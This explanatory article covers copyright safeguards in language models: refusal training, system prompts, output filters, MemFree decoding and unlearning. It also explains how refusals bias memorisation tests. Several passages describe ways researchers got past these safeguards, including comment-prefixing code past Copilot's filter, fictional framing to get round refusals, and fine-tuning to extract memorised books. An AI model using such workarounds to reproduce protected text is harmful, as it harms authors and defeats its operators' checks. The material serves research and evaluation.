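| Pastes in the first verse and asks for the second | Decline | The model may not fill in missing parts |
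| Gives a link to the lyrics and asks for a translation | Decline | The exception covers only text that the user includes directly |

OpenAI treats text supplied by the user differently because the user already has it, so translating or reformatting it adds little to their ability to do harm. The model should also assume that the user has permission to provide the text, since OpenAI's terms forbid using its services to violate other people's rights.

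OpenAI's models have been both stricter and looser than its rules. GPT-4 Turbo sometimes refused to repeat text that the user had supplied, while GPT-4o seldom declined when a prompt just gave it the start of a song. Both models are older than the 2025 edition, but OpenAI's models still don't fully follow the rules. Constantin reported that when OpenAI published the October 2026 Spec, it admitted that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

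### Stated reasons and likely motives

OpenAI has given three reasons that bear on quotation. Its creators' rule refers to respect for authors and their rights, and its January 2024 statement treats recitation as a technical fault. The 2025 Spec also lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as a general goal, but not as a reason for the lyrics rule in particular.

Outsiders put more weight on the lawsuits. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI companies have cited the effectiveness of their safeguards when defending themselves against copyright claims. It also quotes OpenAI's 2023 statement to the US Copyright Office that "the models do not store copies of the information that they ...". Google made a similar statement that year. A chatbot that recited pages of a novel on request made such statements hard to believe, so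 both companies had a motive to prevent it. This does not show that the motive was why OpenAI retrained its models in 2023.

Some safeguards are hard to explain by legal caution alone. Liu and colleagues note that some companies tell their models not to imitate the styles of living artists, although copyright generally does not protect style.

Companies may also have commercial reasons to limit quotation. The GPT-4o system card mentions partnerships that give OpenAI access to paywalled material. A publisher that sells access to its articles has good reason to object if a chatbot reproduces them for free. In December 2023, two weeks before the Times sued, OpenAI agreed to pay the German publisher Axel Springer for the use of its journalism. The deal allowed ChatGPT to show summaries of Axel Springer's articles, including paywalled ones, with links to the originals.

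## How do the safeguards work?

Some safeguards change the data a model trains on or the way developers train it, and so can affect what its weights hold. Others leave the weights alone and only limit what reaches the user. Liu and colleagues note in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that companies use several safeguards together, so when a user asks for a passage and doesn't get it, they often can't tell which safeguard was responsible.

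| Safeguard | What it changes | What the user usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates or excluding works | The training data, and so what the model can store | Vague or invented text in place of the passage |
| Unlearning | The weights, with the aim of removing a text | Vague or invented text in place of the passage |
| Refusal training | The weights, with the aim of changing the reply | A refusal, often with an offer of a summary |
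| System prompt | The instructions that come before the conversation | A refusal, often with an offer of a summary |
| Output filter | Whether the model's text reaches the user | An error, an empty reply or one that breaks off |
| Blocking during generation | The choice of each next token | Fluent text that departs from the original |

### Refusal training

Refusal training works like the rest of chat training. Developers collect example conversations in which a user asks for a song's lyrics and the assistant declines and offers a summary. Training on these examples makes each token of such a reply more probable after a similar request. The first few tokens matter most, because the model is most likely to continue with a refusal after "I'm sorry, but I can't" and with the lyrics after the first line of the song.

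Preference ratings then strengthen the habit. The model writes two replies to the same request, and a person, or another model working from written rules, picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a separate model that scores replies. In the standard version, if replies A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the estimated probability that a rater would prefer A is

P(A preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

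A lead of two points therefore means a probability of about 88%. Next, developers adjust the chat model towards replies with high scores, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, the ideal outcome is

new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) ÷ β)

Suppose a model would recite a passage nine times out of ten and decline once, and that declining scores four points higher, with β set to 1. The odds of declining rise from 1 in 9 to about 6 to 1, so the model declines 86% of the time. If declining scores eight points higher, the model declines 99.7% of the time. The probability of reciting the passage never reaches zero, and the model's weights can still contain the text.

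The training also works best on requests that resemble the training examples. This may be why GPT-4 refused to quote *The Hobbit* but supplied its opening as a "poem", and why GPT-4o declined direct requests for bestsellers but not continuation probes. Developers also apply this training to different extents. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues told four models to continue the opening of a book word for word. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied.

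A model that withholds only protected text also has to distinguish it from unprotected text, usually without looking anything up. Its weights hold associations between titles, authors, dates and writing styles, but no register of copyrights. These associations are good clues for a famous book but poor ones in harder cases. A new translation of the *Odyssey* has its own copyright, although Homer's poem has none. Copyright also expires at different times in different countries, and the model may have no information about where the user lives. If the user pastes an unnamed passage, the model may have to go by style, and a recent historical novel can read like a Victorian one.

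The typical errors are therefore refusing to quote public-domain works and quoting copyrighted ones. GPT-4 made some of the mistaken refusals while giving the book's correct publication date, so ignorance doesn't explain them all. More likely, the model learned to decline a certain kind of request, such as one for the first page of a novel, and does so even when the novel is by Dickens.

### System prompts

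A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's first message. The model processes it along with the rest of the conversation, so an instruction not to quote lyrics makes lyrics less likely in every reply. The prompt does not change the model's weights, so a company can tighten or loosen its limits on quotation without retraining the model.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, including past versions. In September 2026, *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the latest instructions on lyrics.

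OpenAI's instructions are harder to establish. Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt*, which purports to show the prompt from August 2025, contains the line "Do not reproduce song lyrics or any other copyrighted material, even if asked." Çıtak (2025) reported in *Reddit post claims GPT-5 system prompt leak* that OpenAI had not confirmed the alleged prompt then circulating on Reddit and GitHub. Chat models can also invent a plausible prompt when users ask for theirs, so the line is weak evidence. If genuine, it is stricter than OpenAI's published rules, which let the model reformat lyrics that a user has pasted in.

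The same model can have different instructions in different products. Anthropic applies its published system prompts to Claude's website and mobile apps but not to its API, the interface through which other companies' software, and most researchers, use the model. A test through the API therefore leaves out one of the safeguards that an ordinary user meets. Companies that build on a model can also add their own instructions. Under Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*, Azure OpenAI Service customers who want Microsoft to defend them against claims over the model's output must tell the model to avoid copyright infringement, test their product for copied text and keep the results. Products that generate open-ended text also need an output filter.

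A user can't tell whether a refusal comes from a system prompt or from training, because the model writes the refusal in both cases. The two safeguards also fail in similar ways. An instruction only makes a refusal more likely, so the model may still quote copyrighted text when a request takes an unusual form, or refuse to quote a poem that anyone may copy.

### How an output filter finds a match

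An output filter is separate software that checks the model's text. It needs an index of works to look for and a rule for what counts as a match.

Safeguards commonly use hashing, because comparing every reply with the full text of every protected work would be far too slow. A hash function turns a sequence of words into a number, and the same sequence always produces the same number. Software takes every overlapping run of, say, ten words from each protected work and stores the hash of each run in an index. It then hashes the ten-word runs in a new reply and looks them up in the index. A look-up takes about the same time in a large index as in a small one.

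Hashing finds only exact matches. If the reply has "gray" where the book has "grey", the two runs get unrelated numbers. Filters can first remove trivial differences, such as capital letters and extra spaces, but they can't remove every difference in wording.

The length of the run matters because changing one word breaks the match for every run that includes it. A text of *m* words contains *m* − *n* + 1 overlapping runs of *n* words. The table shows what happens when a model copies a 100-word passage but changes the fiftieth word.

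| Length of run | Runs in the passage | Runs that still match |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 91 | 81 |
| 40 words | 61 | 21 |
| 60 words | 41 | 0 |

A filter that looks for matching runs of 60 words can miss a whole passage because of a single change. Matching shorter runs catches edited copies and brief quotations, but it also flags proverbs, legal formulas and other phrases that many writers use.

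Microsoft's filter, Protected Material Detection, compares a model's output with an index of third-party text and returns "true" or "false" (Shao, 2024, *GA release of Protected Material Detection in Azure AI Content Safety*). Its limits vary by the kind of text. Microsoft allows up to 11 words of a song's lyrics but about 200 characters of a news article. Eleven words can be most of a chorus but may be only the headline of a news story. For recipes, the filter ignores lists of ingredients and basic instructions, which have little or no copyright protection, and looks for 40 or more characters of anecdote or creative description.

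The index also covers less than its name suggests. Its fourth category, "selected web content", includes only the medical site WebMD, and none of the four categories covers books. Microsoft nevertheless recommends the filter to marketing agencies that want to avoid publishing excerpts from books.

Chat products often show a reply while the model is still writing it. A filter can check each piece of text before the user sees it, which slows the reply, or check it afterwards. For filters that check afterwards, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, so the user may have received some 170 words of that text before the reply stops.

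### The code filter in GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, has had an optional filter since June 2022. It blocks suggestions of 150 or more characters that match public code, according to GitHub's *Preview* (2022). Salva explains in *How GitHub Copilot handles data* that the filter strips spaces, tabs and line breaks from a suggestion and compares the rest with an index of the public code on GitHub. If it finds a match, Copilot discards the suggestion and moves on to the next one in the queue, so the programmer sees either another suggestion or none.

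The search covers billions of files and has 10 to 20 milliseconds to finish, according to GitHub. Programmers can choose to allow matches, in which case Copilot shows the code's source and licence.

According to Salva, about 1% of suggestions match public code. Most matches occur when a programmer has just started a file or project. The model then has little context, so its most likely continuation is probably code that many existing programs share. Matches are very rare when the programmer's own code surrounds the suggestion.

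An index also goes out of date. GitHub refreshes Copilot's index every few months and leaves out private code and code stored outside GitHub. The version available through Microsoft's Azure service stops at April 2023, so it can't detect code that programmers added to GitHub after that.

Near-verbatim copying is a more serious problem. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (*Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, 2022) tried to get Copilot to reproduce a famous function from the video game *Quake* that quickly calculates one divided by a square root. When they typed the function's normal opening with the filter on, Copilot stopped before completing it. When they put a "#" in front of each line, which marks comments in Python, Copilot wrote out the whole function as comments. It also completed the function when they gave the variables French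 names, and continued to use those names.

Copilot's output sometimes got past the filter without any such trick. When given the start of a widely copied software licence, Copilot continued the text with small misspellings and changes in capitalisation that broke up the match. GitHub may have improved the filter since 2022, but any filter that relies on long exact matches has this weakness.

### Gemini's empty response

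When Google's filter stops a Gemini model, software that uses the model receives the code RECITATION as the reason. In Google Cloud's *FinishReason*, this code means that the content "potentially contains copyright violations". According to Google Cloud, a blocked response has no content field, and the developer gets only the reason that generation stopped.

In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, Daniel reproduces one of these responses from a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash. Its content is empty, and it includes a message that the text may resemble existing copyrighted works. The usage record still counts 347 generated tokens, so the model had written something before the filter stopped it. Users of Daniel's app saw replies break off, followed by a generic error.

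Their app summarises and analyses legal documents that users upload, such as leases, contracts and police reports. Contracts share a lot of standard wording, which may explain some of these matches. In *FinishReason::RECITATION issue wtih my own content via API*, another developer, Halas, reports getting the same code while translating their own website. Every source that Gemini listed for the match was a page of that website. The filter had identified the text correctly but had no means of checking that the user owned it.

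Google's *Troubleshooting guide* advises developers who get this code to make their prompts as unique as possible and to raise the temperature, a setting that increases the chance of the model choosing less probable tokens. Both changes make the output less likely to follow an existing text closely. The advice helps people with legitimate uses, but it also suggests that a memorised passage might get through with a few words changed.

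An outside filter has an advantage over refusal training because retraining the model doesn't remove it. When Liu and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Pro further to turn plot summaries into full text, Google's output filters still reduced how much of some books the researchers could extract.

### Blocking a copy as the model writes it

A filter that checks finished text may have to discard a whole reply because of one copied sentence. Generating a new reply doesn't always help, because a model that gives a passage very high probability will keep producing it. Ippolito and colleagues designed MemFree decoding, which checks each token before adding it to the reply.

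The method relies on n-grams, which are runs of *n* tokens, and works as follows:

1. Before anyone uses the model, software goes through the training data and enters its n-grams in a compact index called a Bloom filter.
2. When the model is writing, it proposes a next token.
3. The software joins this token to the *n* − 1 tokens before it and looks up the resulting n-gram.
4. If the index lists that n-gram, the software sets the token's probability to zero, and the model chooses among the remaining tokens.
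5. If the index doesn't list it, the token stays, and the process repeats for the next one.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To add an n-gram, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To look up an n-gram, the software checks the bits at its positions. If any of them is 0, the n-gram is not in the index. If all of them are 1, it is probably in the index, though other n-grams may have set the same bits. The filter can therefore block a harmless phrase, but it will always catch an n-gram that is in the index.

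With *N* entries, *m* bits and *k* hash functions, the rate of such false alarms is roughly

(1 − e^(−*kN*/*m*))^*k*

With ten bits per entry and seven hash functions, this comes to about 0.8%.

The filter is compact enough to be practical. For the Pile, a public training dataset of about 800 gigabytes, Ippolito and colleagues needed a filter of only 1.6 gigabytes. They kept it small by listing only n-grams that recurred in the data, because models are most likely to memorise repeated text. Listing every ten-token run would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. With the smaller filter, a model can still recite a passage that it memorised from very few copies.

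### A small example

Suppose the training data contains the sentence "the old clock struck nine and the lamp went out", each word is one token, and *n* is 4. The filter lists all seven four-word runs in the sentence. A user types "the old clock", and the model has memorised the rest.

| Text so far | Model's first choice | Run to look up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the old clock | struck | the old clock struck | Listed, so the model uses "chimed" |
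| … old clock chimed | nine | old clock chimed nine | Not listed |
| … clock chimed nine | and | clock chimed nine and | Not listed |
| … chimed nine and | the | chimed nine and the | Not listed |
| … nine and the | lamp | nine and the lamp | Listed, so the model uses "light" |
| … and the light | went | and the light went | Not listed |
| … the light went | out | the light went out | Not listed |

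The result is "the old clock chimed nine and the light went out". It contains none of the listed runs, but eight of its ten words match the original in the same positions. After each forced change, the next few runs include the changed word and so are not on the list. The model can therefore return to the memorised sentence until it has again matched three words in a row. With runs of ten tokens, changing one token in ten is enough, so up to 90% of a passage could remain unchanged.

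The replacements are often trivial, because a model's second choice tends to be a variant of its first. Ippolito and colleagues saw models swap "and" for "&", alter the punctuation or misspell a word. A smaller *n* would force more changes but also block more ordinary language. Even at ten tokens, the filter blocks some common phrases.

MemFree was tested on the GPT-Neo models, which had trained on the Pile, using standard 50-token continuation probes. Similarity was measured with BLEU, which scores shared word sequences from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.75 counted as a near copy. MemFree made the continuations much less similar to the originals, and the average score stayed at about 0.6 even for the largest model. Some near copies remained, many of them lists of numbers. In 0.16% of cases, blocking made the output noticeably more similar to the original, because the forced change happened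 to lead the model back to it.

Without MemFree, up to twice as many passages counted as memorised when near copies were included along with exact ones. Ippolito and colleagues caution that the 0.75 threshold is rough and that a human reader might not call every such passage a copy. Even so, a developer who measures only exact matches will overestimate how well a filter like this works.

The main drawback for users is that nothing shows when MemFree has changed the output. A refusal or an empty response shows that the passage is missing, but MemFree can produce a fluent misquotation that a reader may take for the real text.

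### Changing what the model learns

Developers can also try to keep a text out of the weights. The simplest measure is deduplication, which makes memorisation less likely by removing repeated documents or passages from the training data. Ippolito and colleagues describe it as a pragmatic measure that offers no guarantee, since a model can still memorise a passage that appears only once. Famous books are especially difficult to deduplicate because their best-known lines recur in reviews, essays and fan sites. A program that removes only duplicate documents will leave these lines in, since the documents that quote them are otherwise different.

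Excluding a work altogether is more thorough, but a developer has to find its copies. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web text for the passages they had extracted from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. About 61% of the passages, and 90% of those longer than 150 words, had no exact match there, but 80 of the 81 books they tested were in Books3 or LibGen, another collection of pirated books. This is only circumstantial evidence that the longer passages came from collections of whole books, because the companies may have used other web data. It suggests that leaving out such collections would prevent much of the longest recitation, though shorter quotations would still reach the model through ordinary websites.

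A stricter approach, differentially private training, limits how much any single training example can influence the weights and adds random noise to the updates. It can provide a mathematical guarantee against memorising individual examples. The guarantee is weaker for a book whose text appears in many examples, because the method limits the influence of each example separately. Differentially private training also makes models worse, and in 2022 Ippolito and colleagues wrote that no leading large language model used it.

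If a model has already memorised a work, a developer can retrain it from scratch without that work, which is very expensive for a large model, or try unlearning. Unlearning is further training that aims to remove a particular text while preserving everything else. In a simple version, the developer adjusts the weights to minimise

loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text, so the minus sign trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly. The number λ sets the balance. If it is too low, the passage stays easy to extract. If it is too high, the model may get worse at related material, such as discussing the book or writing ordinary English.

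Deduplication and exclusion act before training, so a passage that they remove entirely never enters the weights. Unlearning starts with a model that has already memorised the passage, and its success is harder to verify. If the model then fails a continuation probe, unlearning may have removed the text, or may only have made the model unlikely to produce it after that particular prompt.

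## What does a refusal do to the result of a probe?

A refusal hides whether the model has memorised the text. Testers who count refusals as failed extractions will underestimate memorisation. Leaving refusals out of the count can still give the wrong answer, because models refuse to quote some kinds of text far more often than others.

### Five causes of an empty result

A chat model may reply to a passage instead of continuing it. Chat software puts markers around each message to show whose turn it is, and the model starts writing only after the marker for its own turn. It therefore begins a new message, whereas a base model would continue from the middle of the sentence. Nasr and colleagues gave ChatGPT a description of the BBC that broke off just before the number of staff, and asked it to continue. ChatGPT apologised and replied that the information was incomplete, although they later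 showed that it had memorised the passage.

Nasr and colleagues generated 50 million tokens with gpt-3.5-turbo, and only 0.02% were in 50-token runs copied from a large collection of web text. The figure was about 0.85%, some 40 times as high, for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a presumably comparable model that continues text directly. Even OPT 1.3B, a far smaller open model, reached 0.031%. These figures don't separate the effects of the chat format and refusal training, since gpt-3.5-turbo had both.

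A refusal can also lower a similarity score, even if the model has memorised the text. In *RECAP*, Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025) gave four models continuation probes and scored the replies with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how many words two texts share in the same order. On copyrighted books, GPT-4.1 scored 0.179 and DeepSeek-V3 0.139, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.027 and Claude 3.7 0.008. Duarte and colleagues think the low scores are probably due to training against verbatim copying. A score as close to zero as 0.008 is a sign of refusals rather than a lack of memorisation, because even an invented passage would normally score higher by sharing words such as "the" and "and" with the original.

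How often a model refuses also depends on the prompt. In the same year, Ahmed and colleagues found the opposite pattern in two of these models. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with their continuation prompt, while GPT-4.1 refused it. Testers therefore can't assume that a model's refusal rate in one study will hold in another with a different prompt.

An output filter can remove a passage after the model has reproduced it. Freeman and colleagues found two signs of this in OpenAI's models: a flag that gave the reason the reply had stopped, and an unusually long delay. They judged the delay against the models' response times on 100 ordinary questions. The filter also blocked articles that they had pasted into the prompt for the model to repeat. A blocked reply is therefore evidence of memorisation only if the prompt did not already contain the blocked text.

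Models sometimes return empty replies for reasons other than a copyright filter. In *LLMs and Memorization*, the German model Luminous gave no answer, often just an empty reply, to 35.7% of requests for copyrighted books and 32.8% of requests for public-domain books. A copyright filter should have produced a much larger difference.

The model may also paraphrase the text. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles and describes replies from OpenAI's models that summarised the article, cut parts of it, or promised the full text and then stopped partway. Such replies are easy to miss because they may contain no refusal phrase. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the article on abortion 100 times, it refused openly 88 times and withheld the text without an open refusal the other 12.

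A close paraphrase is only weak evidence that the model has memorised the original, because a headline is often enough to guess roughly what an article covers. Freeman and colleagues asked GPT-4 for news articles by title and measured how similar its versions were in meaning to the real ones. The average score was 0.63 for articles it had probably trained on and 0.65 for articles published after its training.

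Finally, the model may never have memorised the passage. The best sign of this is a fluent but wrong continuation, because it shows that the model did not refuse. It is still not proof, as GPT-3.5's uneven attempts at *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* showed. The statistical test that Cooper and colleagues propose in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* can therefore support a claim that a model has memorised a passage, but never a claim that it has not.

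| Cause | Typical reply | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Chat training | A comment on the passage, or a question about what the user wants | Ask explicitly for a continuation |
| Refusal training | An apology, often with an offer of a summary | Send the same request for a public-domain text |
| Output filter | An error, an empty reply or text that breaks off | Look at the stated stop reason and the response time |
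| Paraphrase | The right content in other words | Compare it with the model's version of a text it cannot have seen |
| Text not memorised | Fluent but wrong text | Repeat the probe, and compare the results with those for unseen texts |

The reason stated in a refusal is a poor guide to its cause. In the Wikipedia tests, 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text. One of these refusals was for an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet GPT-4.1 had repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

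### How a low compliance rate hides memorisation

The compliance rate is the share of probes that the model tries to answer with the requested text. In the simplest case, the model reproduces a memorised passage whenever it tries, and it is equally willing to try for every passage. Then

observed rate = memorised share × compliance rate

Suppose a model has memorised 30% of the passages in a test. If its compliance rate is 90%, the test finds 27%. If the developer then trains the model to refuse and the compliance rate falls to 5%, the same test finds 1.5%. The result is one-eighteenth of what it was, although the model has memorised as much as before.

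An output filter adds another factor to the formula, the share of reproduced passages that get past it. If a fifth get past, the 27% in the first example becomes 5.4%.

Dividing the observed rate by the compliance rate gives an estimate of memorisation, but the estimate is imprecise when compliance is low because there are few successes to count. In the example, 1.5% divided by 5% gives 30%. In a test of 1,000 passages, the tester should expect about 15 successes, but chance alone could easily make it 8 or 22, so the estimate could fall anywhere between roughly 15% and 45%. With a compliance rate of 90%, the same test would give an estimate between about 27% and 33%.

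A more serious problem is that the formula requires the compliance rate for memorised passages. The tester can count refusals across the whole test, but can't tell which of the refused passages the model has memorised.

### Why leaving out refusals does not repair the estimate

Another common approach is to discard the refusals and calculate the memorisation rate from the probes that the model answered. This works only if the model refuses memorised and unmemorised passages equally often. A copyright safeguard is likely to make it refuse memorised passages more often, because famous books are more likely both to be memorised and to trigger a refusal.

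Suppose a test contains 100 passages, 40 from famous books and 60 from obscure ones. The model has memorised 24 of the passages from the famous books and six of those from the obscure books. It refuses 90% of requests for passages in the famous group and 10% in the obscure group. Within each group, it refuses memorised and unmemorised passages equally often. The table shows averages over many runs, so it contains fractions.

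| | Famous | Obscure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Memorised | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Refused | 36 | 6 | 42 |
| Answered | 4 | 54 | 58 |
| Answered and memorised | 2.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 |

The model has memorised 30% of the passages. If the tester counts refusals as failures, the measured rate is 7.8%. If the tester discards them, 58% of the passages remain and the measured rate is about 13% (7.8 out of 58), still less than half the true figure. Famous passages make up 40% of the test but only 7% of the answers, so this estimate mostly reflects the obscure books.

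A tester who knows which passages are famous can get a better estimate by calculating the rate separately for famous and obscure passages. Of the passages it answers, the model reproduces 60% of the famous ones and 10% of the obscure ones. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the passages gives 40% × 60% + 60% × 10% = 30%.

This correction relies on about four answers for the famous books, so a single unusual result could change it a lot. It also fails if the model tends to refuse the passages it recognises. The few famous passages it answers would then mostly be ones it hadn't memorised, and the rate for famous books would be too low.

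Without assumptions about the refused passages, the tester can only give a range. The model might have memorised none of the 42 refused passages or all of them, so the true figure lies somewhere between 7.8% and 49.8%. This range is too wide to be very informative, but reporting it is more honest than reporting 13%.

Tests for social bias have the same weakness. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) points out that if testers discard refusals before scoring, they can't detect a model that refuses prompts about one group more often than prompts about another. The study found such a difference in only one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but the problem can arise in any test that discards refusals.

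### GPT-4 and the New York Times articles

Freeman and colleagues' 2024 study of news articles shows how much discarded replies can matter in practice. It used three sets of New York Times articles:

- 99 articles from Exhibit J, the newspaper's list of articles that OpenAI's models had allegedly memorised
- 100 other articles published by 27 December 2022, which the models had probably trained on
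- 90 articles published from 5 July 2024 onwards, too late for any of the models to have trained on them

The researchers gave these to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. They tried three prompts, the last of which supplied the opening of the article, and used a fictional scenario to get round refusals.

They compared the replies with the articles in five ways. Their main measure was the longest unbroken run of characters that the two shared. They also counted the single-character edits needed to turn the reply into the article, and the characters that the two had in common in the same order, with gaps allowed. The last two measures were the overlap of short word sequences and the similarity in meaning.

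The choice of measure could reverse the result. With the third prompt, GPT-4's longest unbroken match averaged 69.5 characters for the Exhibit J articles and 26.9 for the unseen ones. When gaps were allowed, the Exhibit J articles scored 491 characters and the unseen ones 1,045. The unbroken match is a better sign of copying. Long texts share many letters by chance, so a count that allows gaps tends to increase with the length of the texts.

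For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the researchers excluded articles when the model refused, a filter blocked the reply, or the reply was otherwise unusable. The table shows the share of articles excluded.

| Model and prompt | Exhibit J | Other older articles | Unseen articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first prompt | 53% | 3% | 1% |
| GPT-4, third prompt | 69% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus, first prompt | 73% | 83% | 66% |
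| Claude Opus, third prompt | 36% | 15% | 7% |

GPT-4's exclusions covered more than half of the Exhibit J articles but hardly any of the others, as one would expect from a filter that blocks long exact matches with particular articles. Claude Opus's exclusions with the first prompt were common even for articles it could not have seen, so it was probably refusing this kind of request, whether or not it had memorised the article.

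The study's more detailed results for GPT-3.5 Turbo fit this explanation. With the third prompt, the filter blocked 22% of the Exhibit J articles and 1% of the other older ones. Refusals and otherwise unusable replies accounted for another 14% of the Exhibit J articles, but 32% of the unseen ones. Filter blocks, unlike refusals, were therefore much more common for text the model was likely to have memorised, and a tester who counts the two together loses this evidence.

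From the articles that remained, Freeman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's models were less likely to reproduce text than the other three companies' models. Claude Opus's average match for ordinary older articles was even longer than GPT-4's for the Exhibit J articles. The researchers thought OpenAI's filtering was the likely reason, and noted that they had run the tests at least six months after the newspaper sued.

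The ranking does not show that GPT-4 had memorised less. With the third prompt, its average for Exhibit J comes from only about 31 of the 99 articles. The missing articles probably include many of its longest matches, because the filter blocks long matches. The researchers call a content filter an implicit admission that the model is producing copied text. They reported no such exclusions for Meta's and Mistral's models, so the ranking compares two companies' filtered output with the unfiltered output of two others.

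It also doesn't show how much copied text users would have received. To measure that, a refused or blocked article should count as zero, since the user gets none of it. GPT-4's average for Exhibit J would then fall from 69.5 characters to about 22, below its average for articles it had never seen. That would be a reasonable measure of what reached users, but a very poor one of memorisation.

The ranking shows only that when OpenAI's models returned a usable reply in these tests, it contained shorter copied passages than the other companies' models produced. Even this comparison needs some caution, because most of the averages are short. A 50-token match is about 200 characters long, nearly three times GPT-4's average for Exhibit J. GPT-4's average for the other older articles was only four characters above its average for the unseen ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

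### How to report refusals

Testers should report the number of probes they sent and count open refusals, blocked replies, paraphrases and wrong text separately. Readers can then recalculate the result under different assumptions about the refusals. In *SHIELD*, Liu and colleagues report refusal rates alongside the length of the matches, and *LLMs and Memorization* sorts replies into seven categories.

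Counting refusals by searching for stock phrases is easy, but the method needs regular checking. The Wikipedia tests needed an almost completely new list of phrases when they moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. A tester who kept the old list would have missed many of GPT-5's refusals and might have concluded that it was much more compliant than GPT-4.1. Reading a sample of the replies by hand would reveal the mistake.

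A test also needs two kinds of control. Public-domain texts show whether the model will recite anything at all in response to the prompt, as Mueller and colleagues' comparison did for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Texts published after the model's training show what scores look like without memorisation. Cooper and colleagues turn the second comparison into a formal test. If *N* unseen texts serve as controls,

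*p* = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the passage) ÷ (*N* + 1)

A small *p* means that hardly any unseen text scores as well as the passage, which is evidence that the model has memorised the passage. With 90 controls, as in Freeman and colleagues' study, *p* cannot fall below 1 in 91, or about 1.1%. The controls must resemble the passage in source, length and format, and the tester must treat them exactly as he or she treats the passage.

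If a model refuses everything, the passage and all the controls get the same score, so *p* is 1 and the test is inconclusive. Without controls, the tester would see only a score of zero and might report it as a sign that the model had memorised nothing.

Every result also needs a date and an exact model version, because companies change their models and safeguards without notice. For this reason, Ahmed and colleagues ran their tests only between mid-August and mid-September 2025. The version names they list for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 include a date, but "gemini-2.5-pro" and "grok-3" do not, so for those two only the test dates show which version they used. They also used different settings for each model and declined to rank the four, which is sensible because refusals depend so much on the set-up.

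Refusal rates can change within weeks. In the Wikipedia tests, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60% between 18 August and 1 September 2025. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI had changed a policy. Anyone running a memorisation test over the same fortnight could have recorded a similar change and mistaken it for a change in what the model had memorised.

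Testers should send each request several times. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested how consistently small open models refused harmful requests. Decisions flipped between runs at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, where replies should in principle be identical, and 19.4% at temperature 1. The study recommends at least three attempts per prompt. It covers safety refusals, so copyright refusals may be more or less stable.

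Three attempts may be too few for borderline cases. GPT-4.1 had not refused the Wikipedia article on anti-abortion movements in the regular tests, but it refused 75 of the 100 times the researchers repeated the request. At that rate, the model would refuse all three attempts 42% of the time, and a tester could easily conclude that it always refuses.

More attempts will not help if the model never complies. GPT-4.1 refused the article on the history of abortion all 100 times. If a model refuses a copyrighted passage this consistently, a tester needs other evidence, such as results from the base model behind the chat model. Liu and colleagues were able to test the base model for Llama 3.1 405B in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*.

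## Does the training remove memorised text or only stop the model from saying it?

The training mostly just stops the model from saying memorised text. Researchers took chat models that did not recite books, trained them further on other writing, and then obtained passages of several hundred words from books that the new training did not include. Those passages must already have been in the weights. It is less certain how much of each book was there, because the main study used a score that counts matches as short as five words.

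### Llama before and after chat training

The most direct test is to compare a chat model with the base model it came from. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not released its base model, but Meta has released both versions of Llama 3.1 405B. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu and colleagues measured each version's book coverage, which is roughly the share of a book's words that appear in the model's output in runs of at least five words.

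| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Book coverage |
|---|---|
| Base model | reached 92.0% |
| Chat model | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| Model with further training | 49.7% to 80.3% |

Coverage at least doubled after further training on data that didn't contain the books. A model can't learn a novel's exact wording from such data, so the increase suggests that much of the text was still in the weights after chat training.

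The size of the first drop is harder to interpret because part of it may come from the chat format rather than any training against copying. The gap between 80.3% and 92.0% also doesn't show that chat training erased anything, because the 92.0% is a high point, not an average, and further training might not necessarily undo all the effects of chat training.

The base model's matches included a stretch of 2,680 words. This could be one continuous output or a block that the software pieced together from several, but coincidence is a poor explanation either way. If a model covered 92% of a 100,000-word book and the missing words were scattered at random, the longest unbroken stretch would usually be about 110 words. Real gaps would clump somewhat, which would lengthen the stretches between them, but hardly to 2,680 words.

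### How the coverage score works

The full name of the score is book memorisation coverage, or bmc@5, where the 5 is the minimum length of a match in words. The test prompts contain summaries of the book, and the model has to write each scene out in full. Software then calculates the score as follows:

1. It compares every output with the whole book and marks each run of five or more words that the two share.
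2. It removes any part of a match that also appears in the prompt as a run of five or more words.
3. It discards whatever is left of a match if fewer than five words in a row remain.
4. It combines the surviving matches from all the outputs.

The score is then

bmc@5 = words of the book covered by at least one surviving match ÷ all words in the book

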